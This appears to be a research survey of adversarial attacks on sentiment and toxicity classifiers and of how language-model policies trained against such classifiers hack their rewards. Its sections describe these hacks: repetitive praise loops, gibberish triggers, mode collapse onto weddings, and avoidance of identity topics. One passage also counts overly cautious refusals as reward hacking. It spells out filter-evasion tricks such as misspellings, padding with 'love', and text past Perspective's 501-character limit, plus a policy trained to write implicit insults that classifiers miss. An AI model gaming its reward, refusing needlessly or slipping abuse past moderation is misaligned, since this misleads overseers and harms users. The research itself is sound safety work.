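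Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) report in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* that the words of "zoning tapping fiennes" appear an average of 14 times in the SST training data, compared with 6,700 times for the words of ordinary reviews. They looked for triggers that look more like English. Their attack uses a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. The search adjusts the numbers to mislead the classifier but keeps them close to their starting values, so that the generator still produces the kind of phrase it normally would. They ran the search from 256 starting points, then ranked the resulting phrases by the classifier's accuracy plus a small penalty for text to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. This resembles a KL penalty, but it affected only the final choice among phrases.

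The best of the new triggers was "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents". It cut the accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on negative reviews from 82.57% to 8.55%. "Deeply affecting" is stock praise for a film, which may help explain why the phrase works. A trigger of the same length from Wallace and colleagues' method reduced accuracy to 2.85%, so the more natural wording weakened the attack by only about six points. In paired comparisons, people judged the new triggers more natural 78% of the time. When they judged texts individually, they rated 44% of the new attack texts as natural, compared with 23% for the older triggers and 83% for real text. The new triggers also lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on negative reviews by 51 points, even though the search had not used that classifier.

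*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng et al., 2026) added a penalty for improbable text to the search and allowed only common grammatical patterns. Its trigger "wondrously radiant vitality" cut accuracy on negative SST reviews from 89% to 12%. Unlike the earlier studies, it did not exclude sentiment words, which makes the result harder to interpret. Placing "good, funny, comedy" in front of the negative reviews reduced accuracy to 44%, and a human reader might also hesitate over a bad review that opens with praise. The triggers a language model would most readily write therefore give the least clear evidence of a classifier error.

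### Text built from nothing

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, found universal triggers without using any reviews. They started with a string of "the"s and used the gradient formula to swap words until the classifier was as confident as possible in a chosen label. One of the resulting texts for the positive label was "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall eye-catching captivating aptitude artistry passion". They then treated about 300 such texts as real reviews and searched for a trigger that flipped their labels.

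The triggers then worked on real reviews. "Compassionately hickenlooper gaghan" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 80.3% to 8.1%, almost exactly the result of a trigger the researchers had found using 900 real reviews. It also cut a second classifier's accuracy from 86.9% to 35%. On positive reviews, "useless endurance useless" cut accuracy from 93.6% to 9.6%. The search was supposed to exclude sentiment words, but it evidently failed to exclude "useless", which a reader might well count as a negative opinion.

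Of these attacks, MINIMAL's first step is the closest to policy training. The others all start from a text with a known label and try to make the classifier mislabel it. MINIMAL's first step, like policy training, has no original text or label to preserve, and it generates the whole text solely to get a high score. In effect, it searches for the output of the best policy at β = 0, but it uses gradients and isn't limited to texts that a policy would sample.

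If policies trained without a penalty resemble this attack, they should produce strong, repetitive praise rather than odd words like "blutarsky". The words in such texts are partly predictable from the training data. Singla and colleagues measured how strongly each word in that data was associated with each label, and the words in their positive texts ranked on average at about the 74th percentile for the positive label. "Beautifully", "wonderful" and "enjoyable" were all above the 99th. A developer with the training data could therefore list suspect words before training a policy.

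The classifier is less clearly mistaken here, because most readers would probably call the string of praise positive if they had to choose. They would not call it a review, but the classifier's task did not include judging coherence.

For classifiers that judge how two sentences are logically related, the same procedure instead produced jumbles such as "civilization va physical supersonic prohibits biathlon". Unlike logical relations, sentiment more or less adds up from individual words, so a policy's exploits may be much easier to read when the scorer measures sentiment.

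### Changes of style

A model can also fool a classifier by rewriting a sentence in an unusual style. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) describes one such attack, StyleAdv, which produces ten paraphrases in each of five styles: the Bible, poetry, Shakespeare, song lyrics and tweets. If several of the 50 paraphrases fool the classifier, the attack keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. When researchers introduced style attacks in 2021, more than 90% of attempts on SST sentences succeeded against each of three classifiers.

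Some of these successes may not be classifier errors. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022), which studied classifiers with a hidden trigger planted in their training data, suggests that uncontrolled style transfer may change a sentence's true label. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), which also studied planted triggers, points out that a very distinctive style, such as biblical prose, is easy to spot as an outlier. A policy completing film reviews would seldom start writing biblical prose, but it could drift toward a milder style, such as that of advertising, if the classifier rated it highly.

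### Toxicity classifiers

People who attack a toxicity classifier usually want an abusive comment to receive a low score. The best-known target is Perspective, a service that Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tried its demonstration page that February and reported in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* that small misspellings defeated it. Writing "idiiot" for "idiot" lowered one comment's toxicity score from 84% to 20%, and adding a dot inside "stupid" lowered another comment's score from 86% to 2%. A misspelling that worked in one comment usually worked in others. The choice of misspelling mattered, though, because Perspective gave most misspelled and random words a score of 34%.

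By 2018 these edits were much less effective. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, entered the same nine altered comments into Perspective and got scores between 38% and 94%, up from between 2% and 20% a year earlier. They then removed the spaces from the original comments and added the word "love". All nine scored below 40%, which Perspective labeled unlikely to be toxic.

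They also tested seven hate-speech classifiers from the research literature. Five of these processed whole words, so they treated text without spaces as one unknown word. Removing the spaces and adding "love" made these five miss almost all of the hate speech. The two that processed letters were less affected. Their F1 score, which combines the share of hate speech they catch with the share of flagged text that is hate speech, fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55.

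Adding unrelated words was effective even when the spaces were left in place. Appending 10 to 50 common English words to each hateful message lowered one classifier's F1 score from 0.70 to 0.27. Appending words typical of harmless messages in the classifier's training data lowered it to 0.15. Retraining on padded messages nearly restored the original score. Padding exploits the fact that one insult makes a friendly message abusive, and adding more friendly words doesn't necessarily change that. Any language model can write padding, which isn't true of misspelled insults. If a classifier scores an abusive prompt together with its continuation, a policy could lower the toxicity score just by continuing with pleasant filler.

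Perspective also gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments. When Hosseini and colleagues changed "you're an idiot" to "you're not an idiot", the score fell only from 84% to 73%. When Gröndahl and colleagues added a curse word to "You are great", the score rose from 3% to 82%. In both cases the score depended more on the presence of a word than on how the sentence used it.

The negation problem seems to have persisted. *Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026) inserted "not" before the most toxic words in 800 comments, and Perspective rated only 0.3% of the results non-toxic. This result probably overstates the error rate, because the paper counts every negated comment as harmless while acknowledging that some contained other highly toxic words. The paper's web references date from April 2022, so the tests may be several years older than the paper.

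Early toxicity classifiers also tended to give higher scores to harmless sentences that mentioned identity groups, such as gay people or Muslims. Abusive comments made up an unusually large share of the training examples that named these groups, so the classifiers learned to treat the names themselves as signs of toxicity. Jigsaw later released a data set for studying this "unintended bias". An attacker could use the bias to get harmless comments removed. The same bias gives a policy rewarded for low toxicity an incentive to avoid mentioning the groups at all, and a KL penalty would do little to discourage this.

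### How newer classifiers hold up

Most of these results are old, and several of the classifiers are long obsolete. Recent measurements suggest the weaknesses have persisted, but few of those measurements cover sentiment classifiers.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) tested toxicity classifiers based on BERT and its successor RoBERTa. The classifiers labeled 94% to 95% of ordinary comments correctly and none of the adversarial ones. The zero may be guaranteed by the test set, if it consists only of texts that had already fooled these classifiers. On comments from Jigsaw's data, the best defense was to switch off the two internal components that contributed most to the errors. This raised accuracy on the adversarial texts to 66% for BERT and 73% for RoBERTa, and lowered accuracy on ordinary comments by less than one point. Retraining BERT on a mixture of clean and adversarial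 texts worked about as well on the adversarial texts but lowered accuracy on ordinary comments by six points. No defense on the Jigsaw data labeled more than about three quarters of the adversarial texts correctly. On a second data set, the ranking of the methods was reversed.

Arockiaraj and colleagues attacked and retrained an SST sentiment classifier for 100 rounds. Its accuracy on negative reviews with a trigger added at the start rose from 3% to 49%, so about half of the attacks still succeeded. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews did not fall.

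A classifier that has learned to resist one family of attacks can remain weak against another. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) used adversarial examples to harden a ModernBERT-based detector of AI-written text. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, the detector caught 70% of AI texts with keyboard typos but only 51% of paraphrased ones. Detecting AI text is a different task from judging sentiment, but the pattern would matter for a policy because its outputs look much more like paraphrases than typos.

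*DecisionRobust* (2026) tests whether attacks on Jev, a current decision model, cause more failures than repeating or plainly rewording a request. For comparison with the attacks, the benchmark sent Jev each unchanged request eight more times and tried four plain paraphrases. Jev sometimes changed its decision on identical requests, so an attack's raw success rate partly reflects randomness. However, the combined attacks caused more failures than repetition in all 16 groups of texts. When limited to attacks that preserved the correct label, they also caused more failures than paraphrasing in every group.

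### The families compared

No study appears to have measured how often language models write each kind of text unprompted, so the likelihoods in the table are estimates from the published examples. One experiment shows that a model can learn to use irrelevant words without any attack to copy. In *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards* (2020), a generator was trained to reverse the sentiment of Amazon reviews, as judged by a fixed sentiment classifier. It learned to change nouns to "game" or "phone" because the classifier relied on these words, which were unevenly distributed between positive and negative reviews in the training data. Both words are common enough for any language model to write. Updating the classifier during training reduced the problem.

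The last column of the table shows whether a reader would still give the altered text its original label.

| Family | Published example | Would a language model write it unprompted? | Does the true label survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | "idiot" → "idiiot" | Rarely | Almost always |
| Gradient-guided word swaps | "good" → "terrific" | Often, if the swap keeps to ordinary words | Usually under strict limits, which few swaps meet |
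| Synonym swaps (TextFooler) | "contrived situations" → "engineered circumstances" | Sometimes; many swaps are awkward | Disputed |
| Masked-model swaps (BERT-Attack) | "story" → "plot" | Often | Usually, apart from some antonyms |
| Universal triggers | "zoning tapping fiennes" | Almost never | Yes, if the trigger has no sentiment words |
| Natural-sounding triggers | "wondrously radiant vitality" | Rarely word for word; similar phrases often | Doubtful when the trigger is itself praise |
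| Text built from nothing (MINIMAL, first step) | "energizes energizes captivated" | Almost never as a whole; the single words often | No original label; reads as praise but not as a review |
| Style change | A review in biblical prose | Rarely, unless the prompt invites it | Uncertain |
| Unrelated text | "love" after an insult | Often, as ordinary filler | Yes for abuse |
| Negation | "not an idiot" | Often | No; the text becomes milder but the score stays high |
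| Identity terms | A harmless mention of gay people | Often | Yes; the text stays harmless but the score rises |

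## What policies learn from sentiment classifiers

Several papers describe training a language model with a sentiment classifier's output as the reward, but few include samples of what the model wrote afterward. The published samples come from versions of GPT-2 and range from ordinary cheerful prose to nonsense. The KL penalty, the form of the reward and the training algorithm all affect what the model writes.

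### Cheerful stories with a penalty, gibberish without one

Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment used a small classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative Amazon reviews. It scored each book passage and the policy's continuation together as one text. To plot reward against KL, the researchers trained copies of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that ended at different distances from the starting model. Policies that moved farther from it got higher rewards and produced less natural text.

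They also estimated the best reward available at each distance by drawing many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them with the best-policy formula. After 2 million training continuations, the policies still earned clearly less than this estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap, so a policy that looks harmless after a standard run may still change with more training. At larger distances, the estimate required too much computation because the continuations that determine it almost never appear in samples from the starting model.

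The paper includes nine random continuations from a larger GPT-2 trained on the classifier. Seven are clearly positive. One calls a character "a real hero to the people in town", and another reads "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." The other two introduce some detectives and mention a kidnapping. A few sound more like a customer than a narrator, such as "I love that story. You should read it again." The classifier was trained on product reviews, so it probably scored recommendations highly even in the middle of a novel.

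Human labelers compared this policy with one trained on 5,000 human judgments of which continuation was most "positive and happy", and preferred the policy trained on human judgments in 77% of cases. This shows that the Amazon classifier was a poor substitute for readers' idea of a happy story. It doesn't measure exploitability, because nobody compared the classifier-trained policy with its own starting model.

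The policy trained without a KL penalty produced the same gibberish after all three printed prompts: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The prompts were about love, a quarrel over clothes and an exploded aircraft.

The researchers also replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. They aimed for 30 nats of entropy per 24-token continuation, which is about as much variety as choosing among three or four equally likely tokens at every step. The policy then wrote varied gibberish with the same average score. All six printed samples contain "Love this ride instantly", usually next to fragments of "surprisingly" or names such as Liam and Chloe.

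These strings are the closest published match to a universal trigger. The same words get a high score after unrelated prompts, and their mix of repetition and stray names resembles "comedy comedy blutarsky". The policy found them without gradients from the classifier.

The match is looser in other respects. Wallace and colleagues kept sentiment words out of their triggers, but "Love this ride" is praise. "Easily", "instantly" and "sound" may also be common in positive gadget reviews. Ziegler and colleagues did not paste the strings into negative reviews, so it's unknown whether doing so would flip the label.

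### When the reward is only yes or no

A classifier's label can also serve as the reward, with 1 for text in the desired class and 0 for everything else. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) used this reward to train the smallest GPT-2 to write 40-token texts without a prompt. The classifiers, built on a larger GPT-2, detected "very positive", "positive" and "very negative" text, as well as clickbait. Another 13 tasks required particular words or topics.

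The researchers compared four training methods. REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, used the reward alone. A variant multiplied the reward by the starting model's probability for the text. A third method, following Ziegler and colleagues, adjusted the penalty weight to target a KL of 6 nats. The researchers designed their own method, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), to reproduce the starting model's output with the rejected texts removed. The table shows the text each method produced when the target was "very positive".

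| Training method | Printed sample | Copies in 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GDC | "This book is incredibly rich, entertaining, and extremely enjoyable" | 1 |
| REINFORCE | "High quality performance high quality performance product" | 1 |
| KL penalty | "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" | 4,418 |
| REINFORCE weighted by starting probability | The same sentence | 10,000 |

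REINFORCE repeated words within each text, while the KL-penalized and weighted runs repeated whole texts. Khalifa and colleagues measured the first problem with Dist-1, which falls when a text reuses its own words, and the second with Self-BLEU, which rises when different outputs share phrases. Averaged over the 17 tasks, REINFORCE had low Dist-1 and high Self-BLEU, and the weighted version had the highest Self-BLEU of all. GDC had the best diversity overall, but the classifier accepted only five of its eight random samples for "very positive".

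Word loops are a reliable way for the policy to get the reward, even though a yes-or-no reward is no higher for more extreme praise. The policy samples its words at random, and a text packed with praise is probably accepted whatever the other words are. REINFORCE had no penalty, so every accepted text was equally good.

The policy trained with REINFORCE to target the "very negative" label generated lines such as "It's just awful. It's just stupid." These are repetitive, but any reader would also call them very negative.

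### Why a penalty did not prevent repetition

The best-policy formula does not predict the thousands of identical thank-you notes. All accepted texts earn the same reward, so the best policy would write them in the same proportions to one another as the starting model does. Suppose the starting model writes the note once in 10,000 texts and the classifier accepts 5% of the model's texts. The note then makes up 0.2% of accepted texts, so the best policy would write it at most 20 times in 10,000.

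The KL-penalized policy wrote one newspaper notice 4,418 times and another, which begins "Be the first to know", 3,560 times. Together they made up about 80% of the output. The repetition must come from the training process, which can keep reinforcing a text it happened to sample and reward early. GDC aimed to produce accepted texts in their original proportions, and each of its printed samples appeared only once.

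The penalty was also too weak to stop this. If a policy writes one string with probability *s* and the starting model writes it with probability ρ, the KL between them is at least

$$s \ln\frac{s}{\rho} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-\rho}$$

If the starting model writes a note once in 10,000 texts, raising its share to 44% requires a KL divergence of only about 3.4 nats, well within the target of 6. Writing a trigger with a starting probability of 10⁻¹⁵ equally often would require about 14.6 nats. A KL penalty therefore gives much less protection against repeated boilerplate than against repeated nonsense. Khalifa and colleagues saw a similar loss of diversity in 5 of the 17 KL-penalized runs. The "very negative" run was not one of them. Its eight printed samples were all different, but the classifier accepted only three.

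Repetition was most extreme with the weighted version of REINFORCE. Its reward is highest for a single text, the one the starting model is most likely to write among those the classifier accepts. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, and the policies converged on website notices. For "very negative", all 10,000 outputs began "Problem with the adblockers fixed!" and went on to explain the cause. A reader would call this a neutral technical note, or even good news. The classifier may have reacted to words such as "problem", "unfortunately" and "block".

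The mistake was even clearer in the clickbait task, where the classifier accepted "Still loading" followed by the alphabet and the weighted policy wrote nothing else. These runs are useful for finding classifier errors on text that the starting model already writes, which ordinary attacks don't target.

### Rewards from a word list

The simplest sentiment scorers add up scores for individual words. VADER, a widely used sentiment tool, includes a list of words that ten people rated from −4 to +4. "Great", for example, has a rating of 3.1. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, used this list to reward three small language models for completing film reviews. Their reward was

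$$r = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{w} V(w),\,-10,\,10\right)$$

where *V*(*w*) is the rating of word *w* and "clip" replaces values outside the range from −10 to 10 with the nearest limit. The sum covers both the opening of the review and the policy's completion. It ignores context, so "great" earns as much in a sarcastic remark as in sincere praise.

The highest-scoring text under this scorer is the top-rated word repeated, so finding it doesn't require an attack. Training collapsed when the researchers left the reward unlimited, so they added the clipping. They don't print the collapsed text, but the formula shows why limits help. At their penalty weight of 0.5, a text with 40 uses of "great" would receive an unclipped reward of 24.8, which would multiply its starting probability by about 3 × 10²¹ before rescaling. Clipping reduces the factor to about 5 × 10⁸. The starting probability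 of such repetitive text may also be higher than expected, because language models often assign a high probability to a word they have just repeated several times.

With clipping, the policies' average rewards ranged from 1.43 to 2.07. A reward of 2.07 corresponds to word ratings that add up to about 10, or three to four uses of "great". Reaching the reward limit of 10 would take about 16 uses. On average, these policies did not write long loops of praise, although a few texts may have contained them. The penalty helps explain this, since one extra "great" makes a text only about 3.5 times as likely under the best policy. Marks and colleagues print no samples, so readers can't check whether the praise made sense.

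Padula and Soemers (2024), in *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards*, used the score from the complete VADER tool, which ranges from −1 to 1, as the reward. They also tried a more sophisticated scorer, a film-review classifier based on DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT). Two of their three models learned to raise either score. With the DistilBERT reward, removing the KL penalty made training faster and the final reward higher.

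The theory predicts this result whether or not the policy has found an exploit. Padula and Soemers acknowledge that grammar or style may have deteriorated. They print no samples from this task either, so we can't tell from the higher reward whether the reviews improved.

### One happy subject for every prompt

A policy can also fail by returning to the same subject whatever the prompt, even when its text is fluent and the classifier scores it correctly. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post written at the AI company Conjecture, describes how OpenAI researchers accidentally over-optimized a GPT model against a positive-sentiment scorer. Every story the model continued ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

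The story is a second-hand anecdote, without a KL value or a set of outputs. The post's other main example, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, is a poor one. The post assumed that OpenAI had trained this model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, but according to a correction, it had not. The correction does not concern the wedding model.

One proposed explanation is that the scorer measured sentiment poorly and was much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding would then be the highest-scoring continuation of almost any story. If each story still deserved its high score, readers who judged the stories one at a time would find nothing wrong, and exploitability would be close to zero even though the model had lost most of its variety. Korbak and colleagues' point about variety implies that a better measure of sentiment would not necessarily prevent that loss.

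Khalifa and colleagues' samples are better evidence of the same tendency, and they show the policy narrowing to a style as well as a subject. With "positive" as the target, all eight random samples from REINFORCE begin with "Our", and six mention a celebration. Several are about food, and most read like a brochure for a community event. "Our Mission is bringing together events and fun events" is typical.

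A mistake by Ziegler and colleagues shows that this can happen with unpleasant subjects too. In a run based on human judgments, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy still wrote fluent natural language, but training now favored the lowest-rated text. The labelers correctly followed their instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent.

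### Checking the gain with a second scorer

A second classifier can roughly estimate how much of an average gain is real, which printed samples can't show, provided its errors differ from those of the first. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, rewarded GPT-2 large with the log-odds-like output of a DistilBERT classifier trained on IMDB reviews, then scored the results with a classifier trained on SST. They also had GPT-3.5 mark positive and negative passages in each text, and gave the policy a small extra reward or penalty for the words in those passages.

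The test used web page openings that usually lead GPT-2 to write something negative. The second classifier labeled none of the starting model's continuations positive and 59% of the trained policy's. On neutral openings, the share rose from 50% to 96%. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for another language model to predict, rose only from 11.3 to 13.8, so the policy can't have been writing much gibberish.

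The gain therefore wasn't limited to quirks of the DistilBERT classifier. But both classifiers were trained on film reviews and may share weaknesses, like the classifiers that the same MINIMAL trigger worked against. An earlier paper's policy, trained by reinforcement learning without the GPT-3.5 comments, reached 43% on the negative openings with a perplexity of 15.2. That result comes from a different paper, so the comments may not explain the whole difference.

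Cao and colleagues used the same method to reduce toxicity, with Perspective supplying the main reward. They gave each model 10,000 harmless openings and sampled 25 continuations of each. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the openings. The rate was 4.4% for a policy from an earlier paper, which was trained without the comments, and 0.7% for their own policy. Their policy's perplexity was 11.7, almost the same as the starting model's. Perspective was also used to score toxicity in this test, so we can't tell from these figures whether the policy had exploited it.

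In a further experiment, a policy rewarded only for the comments achieved lower Perspective scores than one rewarded only by Perspective. This gives some reassurance, because a scorer that supplies none of the reward is hard to exploit. However, the method allows the main reward as an input to the commenting model, so the two signals may not have been fully independent. Random comments brought no improvement.

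### Four kinds of output

The observed outputs fall into four kinds, although some fit more than one. The sorting is a judgment based on the printed text, because none of these papers includes human labels for the strange samples.

| Kind of output | Examples | Closest attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that deserves its score | "a real hero to the people in town"; "It's just awful" | None | Random samples |
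| Repetition of strongly weighted words | "High quality performance high quality performance" | Text built from nothing | Random samples |
| Narrowing to one cheerful topic | Wedding parties; community celebrations | Unrelated text; style change | An anecdote and eight random samples |
| Text that misleads the classifier | "These These These sound flowed"; the ad-blocker notice | Universal triggers for the gibberish; none for the notice | Six printed samples for each kind of gibberish; counts from 10,000 outputs for the notice |

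The word loops are the clearest parallel with an attack because they closely resemble the strings of praise from MINIMAL's first step. As with MINIMAL, phrases such as "high quality" might be predictable from the classifier's training data. A deletion test could confirm the parallel.

Wedding scenes resemble the harmless padding that Gröndahl and colleagues added to abusive messages, but only if a cheerful ending leads the classifier to rate a story as positive despite a grim beginning. The story that switched abruptly to an unrelated wedding may be an example. The brochure style resembles the style-change attacks less closely, because those attacks rewrite a text that already has a label.

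None of the printed samples relies on deliberate misspellings or careful synonym swaps. This is unsurprising, because a policy has no original text whose meaning it must preserve.

The evidence is strongest for ordinary praise and word loops, which appear in randomly drawn samples. The repeated notices are also well documented, because Khalifa and colleagues counted every copy. The evidence for gibberish is a few examples, and Ziegler and colleagues don't say how they chose them, though they describe the unpenalized results in general as gibberish. The only evidence for the wedding parties is one recollection. No one appears to have searched any of these classifiers for triggers, so the absence of known triggers from the samples is weak evidence about whether the policies would have matched one found by such a search.

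## What policies learn from toxicity classifiers

Training can reward a policy for either low or high scores from a toxicity classifier. Developers who want a polite model reward low scores. Red teams, who look for a model's failures before release, reward toxic text that the classifier misses, or prompts that lead another model to write text the classifier flags. A classifier can miss abuse or flag harmless text, and the direction of the reward determines which of these errors can earn the policy reward.

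### Rewarding low toxicity

In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained the smallest GPT-2 to continue sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 openings taken from web pages. The reward came from a BERT classifier trained on 1.4 million online comments. Perspective scored the results but supplied none of the reward. Before training, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 20 attempts for 70% of the toxic openings and 23% of the others. After training, the figures were 4% and 0.5%. The two scorers are related, since Jigsaw runs Perspective and published the comments used to train the BERT classifier, but an exploit specific to the BERT classifier would probably not have reduced both rates so much.

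The five printed samples suggest that the policy earned its reward mostly by writing non-toxic text rather than by fooling the classifier. They read like dull office prose. GPT-2 had continued the opening "I am 99 percent sure it was someone being" with something abusive, while the trained policy described the person as an "advisor, guiding the team, and responsible for the team's budget".

The KL penalty in this run was loose. Faal and colleagues adjusted its weight to target a divergence of 18 nats, enough for a policy to write the three-token trigger from the worked example in about half of its outputs. Removing the penalty ruined the text. Three of the five unpenalized samples end by repeating a fragment such as "cour", "prec" or "Recomm", and the other two repeat whole phrases. Three of the five also contain a stock phrase from news reports, such as "the government said today".

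These loops resemble the ones policies learned from sentiment classifiers, but here the classifier is right, because "cour cour cour" is useless but not toxic. Nearly nine in ten of the classifier's training comments were harmless, so it probably treats any text without signs of abuse as harmless. A policy can then get almost the full reward with an enormous range of texts, and only the penalty favors the readable ones.

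In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used Perspective itself as the reward for a larger GPT-2, which wrote up to 48 tokens after each opening. They compared a single reward for the whole text with a separate reward for each sentence.

| Model | Toxicity (worst of 4 samples, averaged) | Perplexity | Distinct two-word sequences |
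|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.947 |
| Reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.943 |
| Reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.949 |

The whole-text reward was 1 − *T*(*y*), where *T* is Perspective's toxicity score for the output *y*. Each sentence's reward was the amount by which it lowered the score of the text so far. If *y*₁ to *yₙ* are the sentences, these rewards add up to

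$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[T(y_1 \ldots y_{j-1}) - T(y_1 \ldots y_j)\bigr] = T(\text{empty text}) - T(y)$$

The two rewards therefore differ only by a constant. If later sentences count as much as earlier ones, the best-policy formula gives the same policy for both. The trained policies differed anyway, because the sentence-level reward gave the training algorithm the location of the toxic text. As with Khalifa and colleagues' thank-you notes, the training process mattered as much as the scorer.

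The sentence-level policy is very unlikely to have written gibberish or word loops, because its perplexity and diversity were close to the starting model's. But these measures would not detect a policy that changed the subject whenever an opening became unpleasant. Perspective supplied the reward and also measured the toxicity, and the study's human evaluation covered a different task.

Sentence-level rewards also directly encourage padding, since a friendly sentence earns a positive reward if it lowers the score of the abusive sentence before it. Longer outputs would allow an even simpler exploit. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service, reports that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. Text beyond that limit had no effect on the reward.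 Wu and colleagues' policy could not benefit because its outputs were only about 200 characters long.

### Avoiding whole subjects

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence that a classifier's bias against identity terms makes models avoid whole subjects, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, although they didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning. They removed documents with high Perspective scores from a language model's training data, steered the model's internal state away from toxicity as it generated text, or used a form of best-of-*n* sampling, drawing up to four continuations and keeping one that a BERT classifier rated harmless.

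All three methods reduced toxicity according to both human raters and Perspective. The raters did not dispute the low scores, but they judged most continuations that still scored above 0.75 after strong detoxification to be harmless. Detoxification had removed most of the real abuse, so false alarms made up a larger share of what the classifier flagged.

Many of these false alarms involved identity terms. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations and in 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5. After the strictest filtering of the training data, it appeared in 30.2% of high-scoring continuations. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and the rest unclear.

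Early in a training run, most of the available reward therefore comes from no longer producing abusive text. Once the policy has stopped producing it, much of the remaining reward comes from avoiding harmless text that the classifier scores as toxic. For the same reason, Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering automatic scores further would make text less toxic to human readers.

The filtered models also became worse at predicting text by and about minority groups. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well. Filtering made its predictions worse for both, but more so for women. Its predictions also got worse by a larger amount on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. Perspective scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned tweets.

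This avoidance largely reflects the classifier's weakness on identity terms, since the model loses the ability to write the harmless comments that the classifier would flag. Some of it would occur even if the classifier made no mistakes, because filtering also removes abusive documents about these groups, and a model trained on less text about a group will predict such text less well.

A KL penalty does almost nothing to stop a policy from avoiding a kind of text. If that text made up a share *q* of the starting model's output and the policy otherwise behaves as before, the divergence is only −ln(1 − *q*). For a word that appears in 0.7% of outputs, this is 0.007 nats. Welbl and colleagues prove a similar result for filtering. Even a filter that rejected every text about female actors could raise a model's average prediction error by only a small, bounded amount.

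The problem also has little effect on exploitability. Suppose 1% of the starting model's outputs are harmless mentions of a minority group and the classifier flags half of them. If a policy stops mentioning the group entirely, its score improves by half a percentage point with no change in true toxicity, so exploitability is only half a point. Detecting the problem requires counting how often the policy mentions each group.

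Faal and colleagues tried to prevent avoidance by improving the reward. They trained their toxicity classifier to also recognize which gender, religion, race or sexual orientation a comment mentioned, so that it could tell a mention from an insult. Its F1 score for toxicity was 0.89, compared with 0.77 for a version trained on toxicity alone. The resulting policy had low toxicity scores on openings about every group they tested, and for most groups its perplexity stayed near or below the starting model's. The exception was religion, where it rose from 71 to 95.

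These results don't show whether the better classifier prevented avoidance. Faal and colleagues report no policy trained against the simpler classifier for comparison. Their test openings also already named the groups, so a policy that never mentioned those groups unprompted would still have passed the test.

Current chatbots may behave similarly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists "overly cautious responses" among its examples of reward hacking in general conversation. Refusing a request, like not mentioning a minority group, avoids text that might score poorly.

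### Insults that the classifier misses

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, rewarded the opposite behavior. Their policy, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, replied to provocative messages. The reward favored replies that were insulting or harmful by implication and penalized replies that an existing toxicity classifier detected. Human annotators then labeled the replies, so this experiment has the gold score that most others lack.

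Before reinforcement learning, the policy learned from examples of implied toxicity written by GPT-3.5. At that stage, annotators judged 54% of its replies toxic, and five classifiers missed an average of 77% of those. Reinforcement learning raised the toxic share to 59% and the average miss rate to 87%. For the classifier used in the reward, the miss rate rose from 64% to 90%. It also rose for the other four, which were not used in training, so the policy had found a weakness the classifiers share. Perspective already missed 97% of the toxic replies before reinforcement learning and missed more than 99% afterward.

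The policy relied on sarcasm, euphemism, metaphor and rhetorical questions, which are a known weak point of toxicity classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically missed implicit hate speech, which readers recognize only with background knowledge.

In another run, Wen and colleagues removed the part of the reward that favored implied toxicity and rewarded the policy only for low classifier scores. This is ordinary detoxification, and it is the closest thing to a measurement of how exploitable a toxicity classifier is. The share of replies that annotators judged toxic fell from 54% to 21%. The remaining toxic replies were harder to detect, and the classifiers missed 86% of them, up from 77%. But because there were fewer toxic replies overall, the number that went undetected fell from about 41 to 18 per 100 replies.

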